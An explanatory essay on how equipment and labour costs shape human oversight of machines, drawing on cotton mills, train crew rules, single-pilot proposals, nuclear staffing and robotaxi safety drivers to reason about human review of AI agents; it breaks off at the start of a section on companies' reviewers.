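Owners of nineteenth-century cotton mills had to decide how many looms each weaver should tend. When a thread broke or a shuttle ran out of yarn, the loom had to stop until the weaver dealt with it. Giving each weaver more looms saved on wages, but stopped looms then stood idle for longer.

In an invented example, a weaver costs 10 a day. Each loom runs for 95% of the day if the weaver has two looms, 88% with three and 78% with four. The last two columns give the cost of the amount of cloth that one loom would make in a day without stopping:

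| Looms per weaver | Share of the day each loom runs | Cost if a loom costs 2 a day | Cost if a loom costs 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 7.4 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 88% | 6.1 | 26.5 |
| 4 | 78% | 5.8 | 28.8 |

The mill does best to give each weaver four looms when looms are cheap but only two when they are expensive, because idle looms would then cost more than the extra weavers. High capital costs can therefore be a reason for more human attention per machine.

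In *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (2003), the economist James Bessen describes how the mills in Lowell, Massachusetts, went from two looms per weaver to three in 1842. Most of their weavers had been young women from farms who worked there only for a time. Afterwards the mills increasingly hired local people, who stayed longer and so had more use for what they learned on the job. In *More Machines, Better Machines… or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen found that changes in wages and machine prices explained little of the century's growth in the amount of cloth a weaver made per hour. Inventions helped, but much of the growth came from better workers, who spent less time monitoring each loom.

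Skill has the same effect in the table. If experienced weavers could keep three looms running for 95% of the day, the cost with expensive looms would fall to 24.6, and the mill would switch from two looms to three.

The comparison with looms fits AI agents that cannot continue without a person. If such an agent tied up expensive hardware, the owner would want someone available to help it quickly. The comparison fits less well where review is optional. A weaver had to mend a broken thread before the loom could make good cloth, but an agent can continue without review and deliver work that contains mistakes. Unlike a loom, the chip can also switch to another customer's job. The cost of AI hardware therefore gives a firm less reason to pay for human attention than the cost of looms gave a mill.

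Reviewers may become more skilled, as the weavers did, and a firm could then safely give each of them more agents to review. But reviewers also finish sooner when they stop reading carefully, so a firm that measures only the time per review cannot tell whether they have become more skilled or less careful.

### Bad answers and full data centres

A seller that charges by result loses money if its AI resolves too few conversations. If each attempt costs 30 cents in computing, the seller in the example with 1,000 conversations spends $300 regardless of the results. At 99 cents per result, it has to resolve at least 304 conversations to cover that cost. A seller that charged per action would collect its $300 even if the AI resolved nothing. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* says that software companies are introducing outcome-based prices to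 address customers' worries about the cost of computing, but it predicts haggling over the definitions.

This gives the seller a good reason to fix the mistakes that customers notice. Zendesk warns that a bot which answers thousands of people without solving their problems is "scaling false success". The warning comes from Zendesk's sales material, but a seller that charges only for verified results does lose revenue when its bot fails to solve problems, unless the check also misses the failure.

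A seller with no spare capacity has little need for agents that run unattended. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more computing than it has already committed to buy. A company whose chips are already busy wants the customers who pay most for each hour of computing, and these may be the ones with valuable work and people to check it. When a person reviews an agent's work, the company loses sales only if the paused agent ties up hardware that another customer could use.

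When chips are scarce, a seller that charges by result can even gain by handing difficult cases to people. If every resolved case brings in 99 cents but a difficult one needs as much computing as ten easy ones, the seller earns more by passing the difficult case to the buyer's staff at once and using the chips for easy ones.

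## Railways, airliners and nuclear plants

Railways, airlines and nuclear power companies own equipment that costs far more than employing the people who run it. Companies in all three industries have tried to run it with fewer people, and regulators have had to decide whether this was safe.

### Freight trains and the second crew member

An American freight railway pays for its own track, bridges and signals as well as its trains. Much of that cost is fixed, but every train needs a crew, and railways have been shrinking crews for decades. The average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's decision in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). A two-person crew consists of an engineer, who drives the train, and a conductor, who is in charge of it, talks to dispatchers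 and deals with problems such as breakdowns.

In 2008 a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required railways to install positive train control on many main lines. This system stops a train automatically if it is about to hit another train, derail because of its speed, enter a work zone or pass through a switch in the wrong position. The industry estimates that the large freight railways spent more than $10 billion on the system. They finished installing it in 2020.

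Railways argued that the system took over much of the conductor's safety role. In 2014 BNSF, one of the largest railways, agreed with union negotiators to run trains with one person aboard on lines that had the system. A conductor elsewhere would support several trains at once. The union's members voted the plan down.

Congress required the railways to buy the system whether or not they kept their conductors, so its cost alone gave them no extra reason to remove anyone. The system mattered because it made one-person trains look less risky. Removing conductors could still have paid for it. To recover $10 billion over 20 years with a 10% return, the railways would need about $1.2 billion a year, which is the cost of about 9,000 conductors if each costs $130,000 a year.

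Railways also worry about competition from trucks. In 2022 their trade association sent the regulator a study that warned that automation could give trucking companies an advantage in labour costs.

### The two-person rule

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, listed eight safety functions that conductors perform and positive train control does not. The system also sometimes breaks down. If a train stops in the wrong place, someone may have to walk back along it to set hand brakes or open a blocked road crossing, and some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. Railway workers told the FRA about accidents that a second crew member had prevented. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive, waved the child away and, in the engineer's view,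 saved the child's life.

In April 2024 the FRA issued a rule that generally requires at least two crew members on a train. Smaller railways can keep the one-person trains they already had, and can start new ones without hazardous cargo if they notify the FRA and follow certain safety rules. To get approval for one-person trains, the largest railways must submit a risk assessment, open it to public comment and show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

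Six railways and two trade groups challenged the rule, but the Eleventh Circuit upheld it two to one on August 11, 2026. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, a union, thanked the Trump administration for defending the rule, which the Biden administration had issued.

The judges disagreed about the cost of the two-person crew rule. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for paperwork and equipment. It left out the saving railways most wanted, the second crew member's wages, reasoning that railways could still avoid paying them by applying for approval. The dissenting judge called this absurd, because the FRA had admitted in court that it expected two-person crews to remain normal.

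### What accident data can show

When the FRA first proposed a two-person rule in 2016, it admitted that it had no reliable data on whether one-person trains were less safe. Its accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab, and the government's accident investigators asked it to record that too.

The best-known accidents don't settle whether larger train crews are safer. In July 2013 an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size had contributed. Later that year an oil train hit a derailed grain train in North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The Federal Railroad Administration first argued that one person could not have done as much, but in 2019 it decided that a well-planned emergency procedure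 could have had the same result.

The FRA also reported that accidents caused by human error became over 40% more frequent between 2013 and 2022. But the largest railways still had at least two people on their main-line trains, so the increase is weak evidence about what would happen with one-person crews.

Serious accidents are so rare that, even with good records, it would take years to find out whether one-person crews are as safe as two-person crews. Suppose one kind of accident happens once in 10 million miles with two-person crews, and a railway runs trains with one-person crews for 5 million miles a year. The railway would need six years without such an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than before. Even if the rate had doubled, there would be a 37% chance of no accident in the first year.

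With so little data, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2019 the FRA dropped its first proposal because nothing showed that one-person trains were less safe. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* reports that a court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because the FRA had also tried to override state laws on crew size without following the usual procedure. Under the 2024 rule, the largest railways must show that one person is as safe as two. When the Eleventh Circuit upheld that rule, the dissenting judge objected that the FRA had changed its mind on largely the same evidence. The majority replied that a safety regulator doesn't have to wait for enough crashes to provide the data. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* sides with the dissent and argues that one-person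 crews have operated safely.

An insurer can measure its AI's ordinary mistakes much more easily than a railway can measure its risk of crashes. If the AI settles 100,000 claims a year, employees can recheck a random 1,000 and estimate the error rate within weeks. Rare and very damaging errors would be as hard to measure as train crashes. A reviewer, like a conductor, may also do useful things outside the job description, such as noticing a new kind of fraud. A test that compares the AI with the reviewer only on the usual task would miss this extra work.

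### From three pilots to two

An airliner costs much more than its pilots. If an aircraft costs $150 million, lasts 20 years and has to earn a 10% return, its capital charge is about $17.6 million a year, or $3,900 per flight hour if it flies 4,500 hours a year. A pilot who costs $300,000 a year and flies 750 hours costs $400 per flight hour. Removing one pilot saves $400 an hour regardless of the aircraft's price.

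The price of the aircraft matters more if the airline cannot find enough pilots. An aircraft idle for lack of a pilot still costs about $48,000 a day, so its owner would pay a lot for permission to fly with a smaller crew. AI companies would be in a similar position if their customers had too few reviewers to keep the chips in use.

Large airliners once carried two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. Until 1965, American rules required a flight engineer on any airliner above a certain weight. The government then replaced the weight limit with a test of how much work the crew had to do, and manufacturers designed cockpits that two people could manage. The number of two-crew jets grew from 39 at ten airlines in 1965 to 2,457 at 227 airlines by the end of 1983, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989).

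Pilots' unions resisted the change, arguing that a third person could share the work in an emergency and help look out for other aircraft. The dispute reached a crisis over the DC-9-80, a new McDonnell Douglas jet designed for two pilots. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that the American government averted a walkout in March 1981 by agreeing to set up a presidential task force. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) held public hearings, met pilots and engineers, and watched crews at work on dozens of flights. It concluded in July that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely. Aviation Week (1981) reported that the finding also covered future aircraft designed for two pilots.

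Boeing had planned the 767 for a cockpit crew of three and changed the cockpit to suit two. Flight engineers gradually disappeared from passenger flights as airlines retired their older aircraft, and flying became much safer over the same decades. Better engines, navigation and warning systems explain much of that improvement, so it is not evidence that smaller crews are safer. Still, the change shows that an industry can remove a person from a dangerous job without the disaster that opponents feared.

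The flight engineer mainly operated equipment, and automatic systems took over that work. The two remaining pilots still checked each other. The closest comparison for AI is an insurer that automates typing and filing but still has an employee read each claim. The current proposal for airliners would remove the second pilot's check for hours at a time.

### One pilot during the cruise

Travel Tomorrow reports that Airbus and Dassault applied to European regulators between 2019 and 2022 for approval of "extended minimum-crew operations". Two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but during the cruise one would rest outside the cockpit while the other flew alone. Airbus argues that this would let pilots organise their time in the cockpit better.

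The proposal would also let airlines carry fewer pilots. A long flight today may need three or four pilots so that some can rest while two are at the controls. If one pilot could fly alone, two might be enough for some of these flights. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says the aim is to extend the limits on how long a crew may fly. Cathay Pacific had discussed smaller crews with manufacturers, but the head of Air France said single-pilot flying was not a priority, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023).

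The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether one pilot could fly the cruise as safely as two (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*). The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots across Europe and ran two experiments in realistic simulators. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep, and an A350 simulator to test how a pilot alone would handle normal flight and equipment failures. In the procedure they tested, the second pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes.

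They found several problems with leaving one pilot alone:

- **Fatigue:** 80% of the crews in the A320 experiment reported high levels of fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
- **Illness:** A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is subtly unwell. No available instrument can detect every kind of illness or impairment that a colleague might notice.
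- **Waking up:** Earlier research suggests that a pilot's thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In an emergency, few pilots would wait that long before helping.
- **Mistakes:** One pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. Nobody corrected the choice until the other pilot returned and the two went through the decision together.

Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits and would be alone for 150 minutes. A member of the cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but might notice an illness too late, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

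Other results were less worrying. Pilots in the A320 experiment did not perform measurably worse after waking, and crews dealt with an engine fire as well as usual, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiment had few participants. Manufacturers also withheld details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not judge how well those systems would replace a second pilot. The researchers concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying single-pilot cruise is more dangerous.

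Rutten and colleagues went through an airline's costs one by one and found that most would not change. Airlines would have to pay for training and new automation, and would see no clear saving unless regulators made a second rule change to let crews work longer hours. The researchers found no sign that regulators planned to do so.

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" before it considers single-pilot flying (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). It has moved its decision on single-pilot cruise from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025) and is preparing specific requirements for AI in cockpits (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). Unions still take the proposal seriously. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a worldwide campaign to keep two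 pilots on every flight. A union leader called the idea "cost-cutting dressed up as progress" (ITF, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*).

By contrast, American regulators tightened the rules for some smaller jets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to let specially trained pilots fly alone in some Cessna Citation business jets that normally require two pilots. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the agency withdrew this permission in September 2026 after finding "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions. A computer-generated summary attached to the article gives single-pilot Citation flights twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights, though poor training may explain part of the difference. The case shows that a regulator who allows less oversight on certain conditions has to check that people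 meet them.

The resting pilot, like an employee who receives a hand-off from an AI, has to understand quickly what has happened and what the problem is. But an insurer can usually take a day to sort out a difficult claim, while the crew of an aircraft in trouble may have only minutes. An AI agent that controls a power grid or defends a computer network is a closer comparison, because a person who steps in late may be no help at all.

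Rose's finding that less profitable airlines had more accidents is consistent with this. The law fixed the minimum number of pilots, so an airline short of money had to cut costs elsewhere.

### Nuclear control rooms

A nuclear plant is very expensive to build, but its fuel is cheap, so the owner wants to run it all the time. A large, 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 per megawatt-hour.

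The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) long-standing rule requires a site with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift, all licensed by the NRC. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls. The NRC adopted these minimums after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misunderstood their instruments and made the accident worse by turning down the emergency cooling. The NRC therefore also required better training and clearer control rooms.

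The owner of a large reactor gains little by cutting operators. Filling one operator position day and night takes about five people. If each costs $200,000 a year, the position costs $1 million a year, about as much as the reactor earns in a day. The position pays for itself if the people filling it prevent one day of lost output each year.

A small reactor of 50 megawatts earns $48,000 a day at the same price, so it takes about 21 days of output to pay for the same position. Companies that design small reactors therefore want to run them with fewer operators, to reduce wages per unit of electricity. They would have the same reason to do so even if the reactors were cheap to build.

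NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single control room. The NRC's table of staffing numbers did not cover such a plant, so NuScale had to justify its own numbers. It had crews deal with difficult situations in a simulator. It also argued that the reactors would cool themselves without human action in the accidents the NRC requires designers to consider. In 2021 the NRC accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run all 12 reactors.

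Each operator in NuScale's plan has four reactors, compared with a quarter of one at a single large reactor, so the oversight ratio is 16 times as high. But the 12 reactors in NuScale's first approved design produce only 600 megawatts together, so the plan needs five operators on a shift for every 1,000 megawatts, compared with four at the large reactor. An oversight ratio can therefore be higher because each machine does less, as well as because each person has more to watch.

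The NRC has moved towards this approach for other new reactors. Part 53, a set of rules that it proposed in October 2024, has no fixed staffing numbers. The owner has to analyse what people need to do and show that the proposed crew can do it. Owners of reactors that stay safe without human action can use operators with a simpler kind of licence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all of its regulations within 18 months, so the older staffing numbers may not last.

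AI developers and regulators could use a similar test, asking what would happen if the human did nothing instead of whether a human is in the loop. An AI that can only suggest a payment is safe by this test, because no money moves until someone acts. An AI that pays claims automatically needs another way to limit the damage, such as a low maximum payment. But nobody can yet predict an AI agent's behaviour as confidently as reactor designers can calculate how heat moves through water and steel.

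### Reactors under new owners

American nuclear plants also provide a test of whether stronger pressure for profit harms safety. Until the late 1990s, most belonged to utilities, and state regulators set the prices those utilities charged. A utility could usually recover its costs and earn a return even if its reactor stood idle longer than necessary. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that earned money only by selling electricity.

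Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared reactors that changed owners with those that did not. They found that deregulation and the growth of companies owning many reactors were associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. They estimated the value of the extra electricity at about $2.5 billion a year. At the prices in the example above, a large reactor that finishes refuelling a week sooner earns an extra $6.7 million.

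Such savings could tempt an owner to rush maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, therefore compared safety records before and after the sales, again using the unsold reactors to account for industry-wide changes. The measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' exposure to radiation and serious violations of NRC rules. Safety did not worsen after the sales, and some measures improved.

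A likely explanation is that safety and output depend on much of the same work. A well-maintained pump is less likely to cause an accident or a shutdown. Neglecting safety can also lead to a costly shutdown while the NRC investigates.

These results are evidence against the simple view that stronger pressure for profit makes dangerous equipment less safe. They are weaker evidence about pressure from capital costs. The new owners had a strong reason to run their reactors as much as possible, but it wasn't a large construction bill. Many of them paid only a small part of what the plants had cost to build, and in many states electricity customers covered much of the old owners' remaining costs.

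The studies also cannot show what would have happened if the owners had been free to cut control room staff as far as they liked, because the NRC's minimum staffing levels applied to old and new owners alike. No American reactor had a meltdown in this period, so Hausman had to study smaller incidents. A change that made a very rare disaster twice as likely might not have appeared in the data.

Before a near-disaster at Ohio's Davis-Besse reactor, the high cost of a shutdown made both the owner and the regulator less careful, despite the owner's interest in safety. In 2001 the NRC wanted FirstEnergy to shut the reactor by the end of the year to check for cracks, but the company persuaded it to wait until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through most of the steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The reactor stayed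 shut for two years, and the repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million. The NRC's inspector general found that the wish to limit FirstEnergy's losses had strongly influenced the delay.

Davis-Besse also shows why it matters whether an owner knows about a danger. FirstEnergy would have lost far less by closing the reactor early, but it did not know about the hole.

### Who could refuse

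In all three industries, the main saving from a smaller crew was in wages. Expensive equipment affected staffing decisions differently in each. Positive train control gave railways an argument for removing conductors, a pilot shortage costs an airline more when its aircraft are expensive, and a large reactor earns so much that cutting its operators is hardly worth the risk. None of these cases shows owners cutting crews mainly to recover the cost of the equipment.

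The companies also needed someone else's permission, which is often not true of a company that uses AI:

| | Person the owners wanted to do without | Who could refuse | How a failure comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight train | The conductor | The FRA, some states and the unions | A collision or derailment |
| Airliner | The flight engineer, then one pilot during the cruise | Aviation regulators | A crash or emergency landing |
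| Nuclear plant | Some of the control-room operators | The NRC | A shutdown or an incident the owner must report |
| AI that settles insurance claims | The employee who reads each claim | Often nobody outside the insurer | A complaint, if the customer notices the mistake |

The need for permission gave people who might be harmed by a mistake some influence over the decision. Railway workers and the public sent the FRA about 13,500 comments on its proposed rule, and more than 98.5% supported it. Workers who want to keep their jobs are not neutral, but they told the regulator about risks that its accident records did not show. Although some uses of AI have oversight rules, an insurer's customers have no similar chance to comment before it stops checking its AI's decisions.

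The need for permission can also keep people in jobs that machines could do safely. Flight engineers and their unions had sincere safety concerns in 1981, but the two-pilot airliner turned out to be very safe. If regulators had required three people in every cockpit, flying would have cost more for no clear benefit. A law that required a person to check every AI decision could also raise costs for no clear benefit.

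Removing a reviewer is also much quicker than removing a pilot. Airbus and Dassault had applied for single-pilot cruise by 2022, and EASA does not expect to decide before 2030. An insurer can turn off human review by changing a software setting. If something goes wrong, it can restore review just as quickly, provided that it notices the problem and still employs people who know how to do the work.

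## Driverless taxis and the removal of the safety driver

While a company is developing a self-driving taxi, or robotaxi, an employee called a safety driver usually sits at the wheel, watches the road and takes over if the software makes a mistake. The company pays this person's wages on top of the cost of the car, its sensors and years of research, so its business plan depends on eventually doing without a safety driver. Because robotaxis use public roads, accident investigators and regulators have recorded how several companies removed their safety drivers.

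### The cost of a person in every car

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American driverless taxi service. In February 2026 it had about 3,000 cars, which each week gave over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 19 rides and 190 miles a day for each car.

The other figures in this example are assumptions:

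- a ride brings in $20;
- a car with its sensors costs $150,000, lasts five years and has to earn a 10% return;
- electricity, cleaning, repairs and insurance cost $45,000 a year;
- an employee costs $30 an hour.

Each car then brings in about $139,000 a year. After a capital charge of $40,000 and running costs of $45,000, $54,000 is left for supervision. A safety driver for 16 hours a day would cost $175,000 a year.

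The alternative is remote assistance, in which staff in an office help cars over a data connection. Keeping one remote worker on duty day and night costs about $263,000 a year, but that worker can serve many cars:

| Supervision | Cost per car per year | Profit or loss per car |
|---|---|---|
| A safety driver in each car | $175,000 | −$121,000 |
| One remote worker for 5 cars | $53,000 | about zero |
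| One remote worker for 43 cars (Waymo's ratio) | $6,000 | $48,000 |
| One remote worker for 100 cars | $3,000 | $51,000 |

The service breaks even when each remote worker oversees about five cars. With a safety driver, the company would lose more than $80,000 a year even if the car were free, so wages are the main reason to remove the driver. More expensive hardware would increase the number of cars each remote worker has to oversee. If a car cost $250,000, the service would need more than nine cars per worker to break even.

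Once the safety driver is gone, cutting remote staff saves much less. Going from 43 cars per remote worker to 100 saves about 50 cents a ride.

These figures exclude development costs. A company that had spent $10 billion on development and wanted to recover it over ten years with a 10% return would need about $1.6 billion a year. At Waymo's ratio, that is the profit from 34,000 cars, 11 times as many as Waymo had. The $10 billion is a sunk cost, but it gives investors a reason to want a large fleet soon.

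### Uber's second operator

Uber tested self-driving Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, where it had 40 cars and 254 operators. At first each car carried two operators. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one operator per car, after installing a tablet that made the recording easier.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time it did, it discarded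 the record of where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the software determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to leave emergencies to the operator. The company had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

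The NTSB concluded that Uber had lost a layer of safety when it removed the second operator, who might have seen the pedestrian or reminded the first operator to watch the road. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Watching a machine that seldom fails is hard, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little to keep its operators alert. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a system that warned them if they looked away. It later sold its self-driving business to Aurora.

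Uber told investigators that using one operator per car instead of two was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. This suggests a wish to save money, since the same staff could cover up to twice as many cars. The operator told investigators that the change came with a new chief executive and seemed more like a policy decision than a technical advance. The NTSB blamed the crash on the operator's distraction, Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and did not list cost pressure as a cause.

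### Cruise's hidden staff

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), carried passengers in San Francisco without safety drivers but still needed many workers. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers for each car and that they stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise said that one remote assistant served 15 to 20 cars. Both figures could be right, because the first covers all shifts and several kinds of work, while the second covers only the assistants on duty. If each of those 1.5 workers cost $60,000 a year, Cruise would spend $90,000 per car, well above the $54,000 available in the example, so most of the labour cost would remain even without a safety driver.

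On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

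A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators. The dragging lasted only seconds, so a remote worker might not have been able to stop it, though a person in the driver's seat would have had a better chance.

### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars.

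In a letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo explained that a car sends a request to a remote assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, such as a blocked lane. The assistant replies with information or a suggested path, which the software can reject. The software usually resolves the problem before the reply arrives. Because the assistants respond to requests and do not watch the cars, they cannot catch a mistake that the software has not noticed.

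It is also hard to tell how much help the cars need. Senator Edward J. Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervened, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's staffing ratio doesn't settle the question. Its cars drive about 340 miles for each hour that an assistant is on duty. If a request took 30 seconds, an assistant could answer 120 an hour, so the cars could in principle receive help every three miles, about as often as Cruise's reportedly did.

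Remote staff can make mistakes too. In one case the NTSB investigated, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information, and the car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

### Is the car safer without a driver?

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a safety driver by June 2026. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

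Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). It compares them with human drivers' crashes in police records from the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust the figure for serious crashes.

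The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, separately compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. It used crash reports from 2021–2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

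Both comparisons have limits. Analysts object that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are also too rare for a precise comparison. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate even 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths. Crash statistics also omit some harm, such as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

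The comparisons also don't show what a safety driver would add, because they measure Waymo's software and remote staff against ordinary drivers, not against the same software with an attentive person at the wheel. Still, the possible benefit is now small for its cost. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a car that drives 69,000 miles a year would have one about every 22 years. Even if a safety driver prevented that crash, employing one for those 22 years would cost about $3.8 million, and most of these injuries are not serious. Spending the money in other ways would almost certainly prevent more injuries.

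Waymo has continued to expand. By September 2026 it operated in 13 metropolitan areas, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and an employee in the front seat of each, as Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes. Chief executive Elon Musk announced the removal of these safety monitors in January 2026, but the Austin fleet appeared to be running entirely without them only in August, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

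James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and more than a million by September 3. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's best week by October was 558,000 miles, compared with Waymo's average of 3.9 million a week that spring.

A million miles of driving is too little to show that a robotaxi is as safe as a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have a serious crash about once every 6 million miles. Tesla would need to drive about 18 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its rate was no higher, which would take more than seven months at its best weekly pace. Minor crashes can give an earlier warning. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical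 of Tesla, reports that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven.

Tesla's remote staff have more control than Waymo's. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. That may free a stuck car, but it can't prevent a crash at normal speed.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab into service. The car has no steering wheel or pedals, so Tesla can't add a conventional safety driver if the software performs poorly. A Cybercab earns nothing if it isn't allowed to drive without one.

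### Permits, reports and deadlines

Waymo spent a decade on development before it opened a driverless service to the public, and its later record supports the decision. Uber cut the number of operators while its software still could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, even though it trained operators to expect this.

State oversight also differed. Arizona had collected no safety information from the companies testing there, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*, although Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. Cruise's permits didn't prevent its accident, but they let the state take its cars off the road within weeks. Texas had no comparable permit when Tesla started operating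 there.

Federal rules mostly apply after a car is in use. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can check them later. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit of the Cybercab's certification that the agency opened on the day the service began. In October, the agency began reviewing a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so the IIHS could count 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars but not calculate a crash rate.

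The effect of financial deadlines is harder to assess. After the Tempe crash, the New York Times reported that Uber's team had been under pressure to start a driverless service by the end of 2018. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Musk's 2025 pay award includes a target of a million robotaxis in service. These goals gave managers reasons to hurry, but the NTSB did not attribute Uber's decision to them, and their effect on Cruise and Tesla is also only inferred. Waymo had large costs to recover too, but Alphabet could pay for years of testing out of its advertising profits.

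## What companies have done with their reviewers

A company that stops checking office work done by AI usually doesn't have to tell anyone, whereas robotaxi companies must report their crashes to a regulator. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore comes from companies that sell AI, interviews with their customers, and leaked memos. Anthropic has published the most data, and it has an interest in showing that people use its models widely and safely.

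### How much work people hand over

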